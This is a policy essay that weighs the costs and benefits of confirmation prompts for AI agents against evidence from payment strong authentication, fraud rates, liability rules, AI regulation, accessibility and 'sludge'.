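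After a failed attempt, the shopper may try again or use another card, and some of the failed attempts were presumably by thieves. But even a small share of permanently lost sales could outweigh the benefit. The Observatoire de la sécurité des moyens de paiement's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) puts the 2025 fraud rate for domestic online card payments in France at 0.06% with strong authentication and 0.13% with neither authentication nor the usual security protocol. If the check caused that whole difference, it would prevent an average of seven cents of fraud on a €100 purchase. If the shop and the customer together lose €10 when a genuine purchase falls through for good, the check does more harm than good once it ends more than 0.7% of genuine purchases.

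Better systems have probably reduced these losses. Shops and banks use a protocol called 3-D Secure to authenticate online card payments. In North America, its success rate rose from 61% in the first seven months of 2024 to 85% in the same period of 2025, according to the *Global Payments Report 2026* from Ravelin, a fraud-prevention company. The success rate when shoppers had to complete an extra step rose only from 84% to 85%, so most of the improvement must have come from elsewhere in the process.

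Familiarity with the extra step also helps. French banks ask cardholders for it twice as often as banks in other markets, yet success rates in France are high. Stripe's *The conversion paradox* attributes this partly to the country's early adoption of chip-and-PIN cards.

People become less careful with an agent's approval prompts as they get used to them. A payment check can still work when the owner is inattentive, because a thief without the owner's phone fails it. It protects much less when the fraudster persuades the owner to approve the payment. Manipulation of this kind accounted for 74% of credit transfer fraud by value in 2024, up from 65% a year earlier. The French observatory estimates that it accounted for €516 million of fraud in 2025, 34% more than in 2024, though this estimate counts all fraud on authenticated card payments and online bank transfers. An agent's approval prompt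 has the same weakness, since it usually confirms only that someone at the keyboard clicked "allow".

### Skipping the check when risk is low

EU rules let providers skip strong authentication for several kinds of payment, including small contactless purchases, repeat payments of the same amount, and payments to recipients the customer has listed as trusted. Providers with low fraud rates can also skip it for remote payments of up to €500 that they judge low-risk, based on signs such as the payer's location and usual behaviour. A provider that skips the check is liable if the payment was unauthorised.

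In France, this selection works well when the shop sends the bank information through 3-D Secure. Payments that banks exempted from strong authentication on this route had a fraud rate of 0.03% in 2025, half that of strongly authenticated payments. The exempted payments had less fraud because the banks selected ones that were already safe, sparing those customers the extra step.

The EBA (2025) warned that new frauds often target payments exempted from strong authentication. Across the EEA in 2024, fraud rates for remote card payments without strong authentication ranged from 0.01% to 0.17%, depending on the kind of payment, compared with 0.033% for all card payments, including those in shops. Trusted lists, which resemble an agent's allow rules, had mixed results. Remote card payments to trusted recipients had less fraud than card payments overall, but credit transfers to trusted recipients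 had more fraud than credit transfers overall, even though customers had to pass strong authentication to add a recipient to the list.

### Rivals and third parties

People comparing two agents will notice confirmation prompts on the first day, but may never see the accidents those prompts prevent. A developer who adds friction can therefore lose users to a rival who doesn't, even when the friction does more good than harm.

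Users have even less reason to accept a prompt when others bear the loss. In the database example, suppose 99% of the $50,000 loss falls on the company's customers. The user's share is $500, so the prompt saves the user $2.50 on average but costs $2.66. A self-interested user would turn it off, even though it prevents an average of $250 of harm overall.

Payment law applies the same requirement to competing banks, so none of them loses customers just by complying, and it makes whoever skips the required check pay for certain losses. The UK has gone further by requiring payment companies to reimburse many victims who are tricked into sending money to scammers. *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (Frontier Economics, 2026) found that the reimbursement requirement seems to have strengthened the commercial case for anti-fraud technology. It also seems to have added friction to some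 payments, though there is limited evidence of serious harm to consumers or businesses more widely. Some of the fraud may have moved elsewhere.

LexisNexis' *Regulatory round-up* (2026) describes a UK Treasury proposal to revoke the technical standards for strong authentication. If the UK goes ahead, researchers could compare British and EU fraud rates to see whether companies that must reimburse victims keep the authentication check voluntarily.

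Making developers liable for harm their agents cause would give them a reason to keep prompts that prevent harm and drop those that only annoy people. But someone has to show who caused the loss, which is harder with a leaked password than with a disputed payment. Small developers may also be unable to pay for a large accident.

Companies sometimes add friction to protect outsiders even when the law doesn't require it. To slow the spread of false news, WhatsApp limits how many chats a user can forward a message to at once. *Fact and Friction*, a study by legal and technical scholars, confirmed many of the company's claims about how its restrictions work but also found many ways around them. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argues in *Levels of Friction* that society should deliberately make antisocial acts more inconvenient than useful ones. He also warns that systems may break when AI removes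 an inconvenience they depended on. For instance, a complaints office may cope only because writing a complaint takes an hour. An agent could file a thousand complaints with almost no effort or expense for its user, so a limit on volume would protect the office better than a prompt asking the user to confirm.

### What the rules expect

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and parts of critical infrastructure, so most ordinary coding agents fall outside the article.

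The article doesn't require a prompt before every action. A company that relied on such prompts would struggle to call its oversight effective if tests showed that its staff approved nearly everything. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Singapore's voluntary framework for agentic AI, launched in January 2026, is closer to the cost-benefit test. It advises organisations to set checkpoints where a person must approve an action, especially a high-stakes or irreversible one, and to check that this oversight works. The secure-by-default guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its foreign partners, also voluntary, puts more weight on safe settings than on approvals, which suits risks that a user cannot judge from a prompt.

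### Paternalism, access and sludge

One objection to deliberate friction is that adults should be free to take risks with their own files. In *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction*, the legal scholars Frischmann and Benesch (2023) defend rules that would require some friction online, such as a delay before a social media post appears. They compare these rules with limits that US law already allows on when, where and how people speak, as long as those limits don't depend on what people say. They also argue that the drive to remove friction does hidden harm to basic human capabilities.

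In Speculative Friction's *The Case for Cognitive Speed Bumps*, Frischmann argues that friction should serve a purpose, such as giving people time to consider the consequences of an action. He compares it to speed bumps, which towns put on some residential streets but not on motorways, and says nobody wants one every five yards.

A delay leaves the choice with the user, which is a good answer to the objection that friction takes away people's choices. It is a less convincing defence of any particular prompt. Unlike a speed bump, a prompt may not slow someone who is inattentive, because they can click through it. A programmer with a tested backup may also know better than the developer how much harm a deletion would do. When only the user stands to lose, the objection is a good reason to provide an easy way to turn the friction off. It is much weaker when an agent can email strangers or expose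 customers' records, because the friction then protects people who never agreed to the risk.

Friction also burdens some people far more than others. A prompt that takes most users ten seconds may take a screen reader user a minute, and someone who relies on an agent because they can't use a mouse gains little if approving each step requires one. The European Commission acknowledges that strong authentication made electronic payments difficult for many consumers, and wants providers to offer methods that work for disabled and older people and for those without a smartphone.

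Agent developers could offer the same check by voice, keyboard or touch. Exempting disabled users from the check would save them time and effort but leave them less protected. If an agent goes ahead unless the user cancels within a few seconds, a slow reader loses the chance to refuse, so users should be able to extend the countdown or make the agent wait for an explicit answer.

Friction can also serve the company that adds it. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use the word "sludge" for friction that keeps people from what they want, such as having to call to cancel a subscription that took one click to start. A developer could show alarming warnings when a user connects a competitor's tool but none for its own equally risky one, and call this a safety measure. Outsiders could test that claim by checking whether the warnings depend on a tool's risk or on who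 makes it, and by asking the developer for evidence that the warnings prevent harm.

An approval prompt that looks protective can still become sludge if its main effect is to shift blame to the user. Payment authentication may have a similar effect. Customers bore about 85% of the losses from credit transfer fraud in 2024, and the EBA and ECB suggest that one reason may be that banks treat every authenticated payment as authorised by the customer. The European Commission questions whether authentication alone proves authorisation. A developer who knows that people approve most dangerous commands has even less reason to treat a click on "allow" as informed consent.
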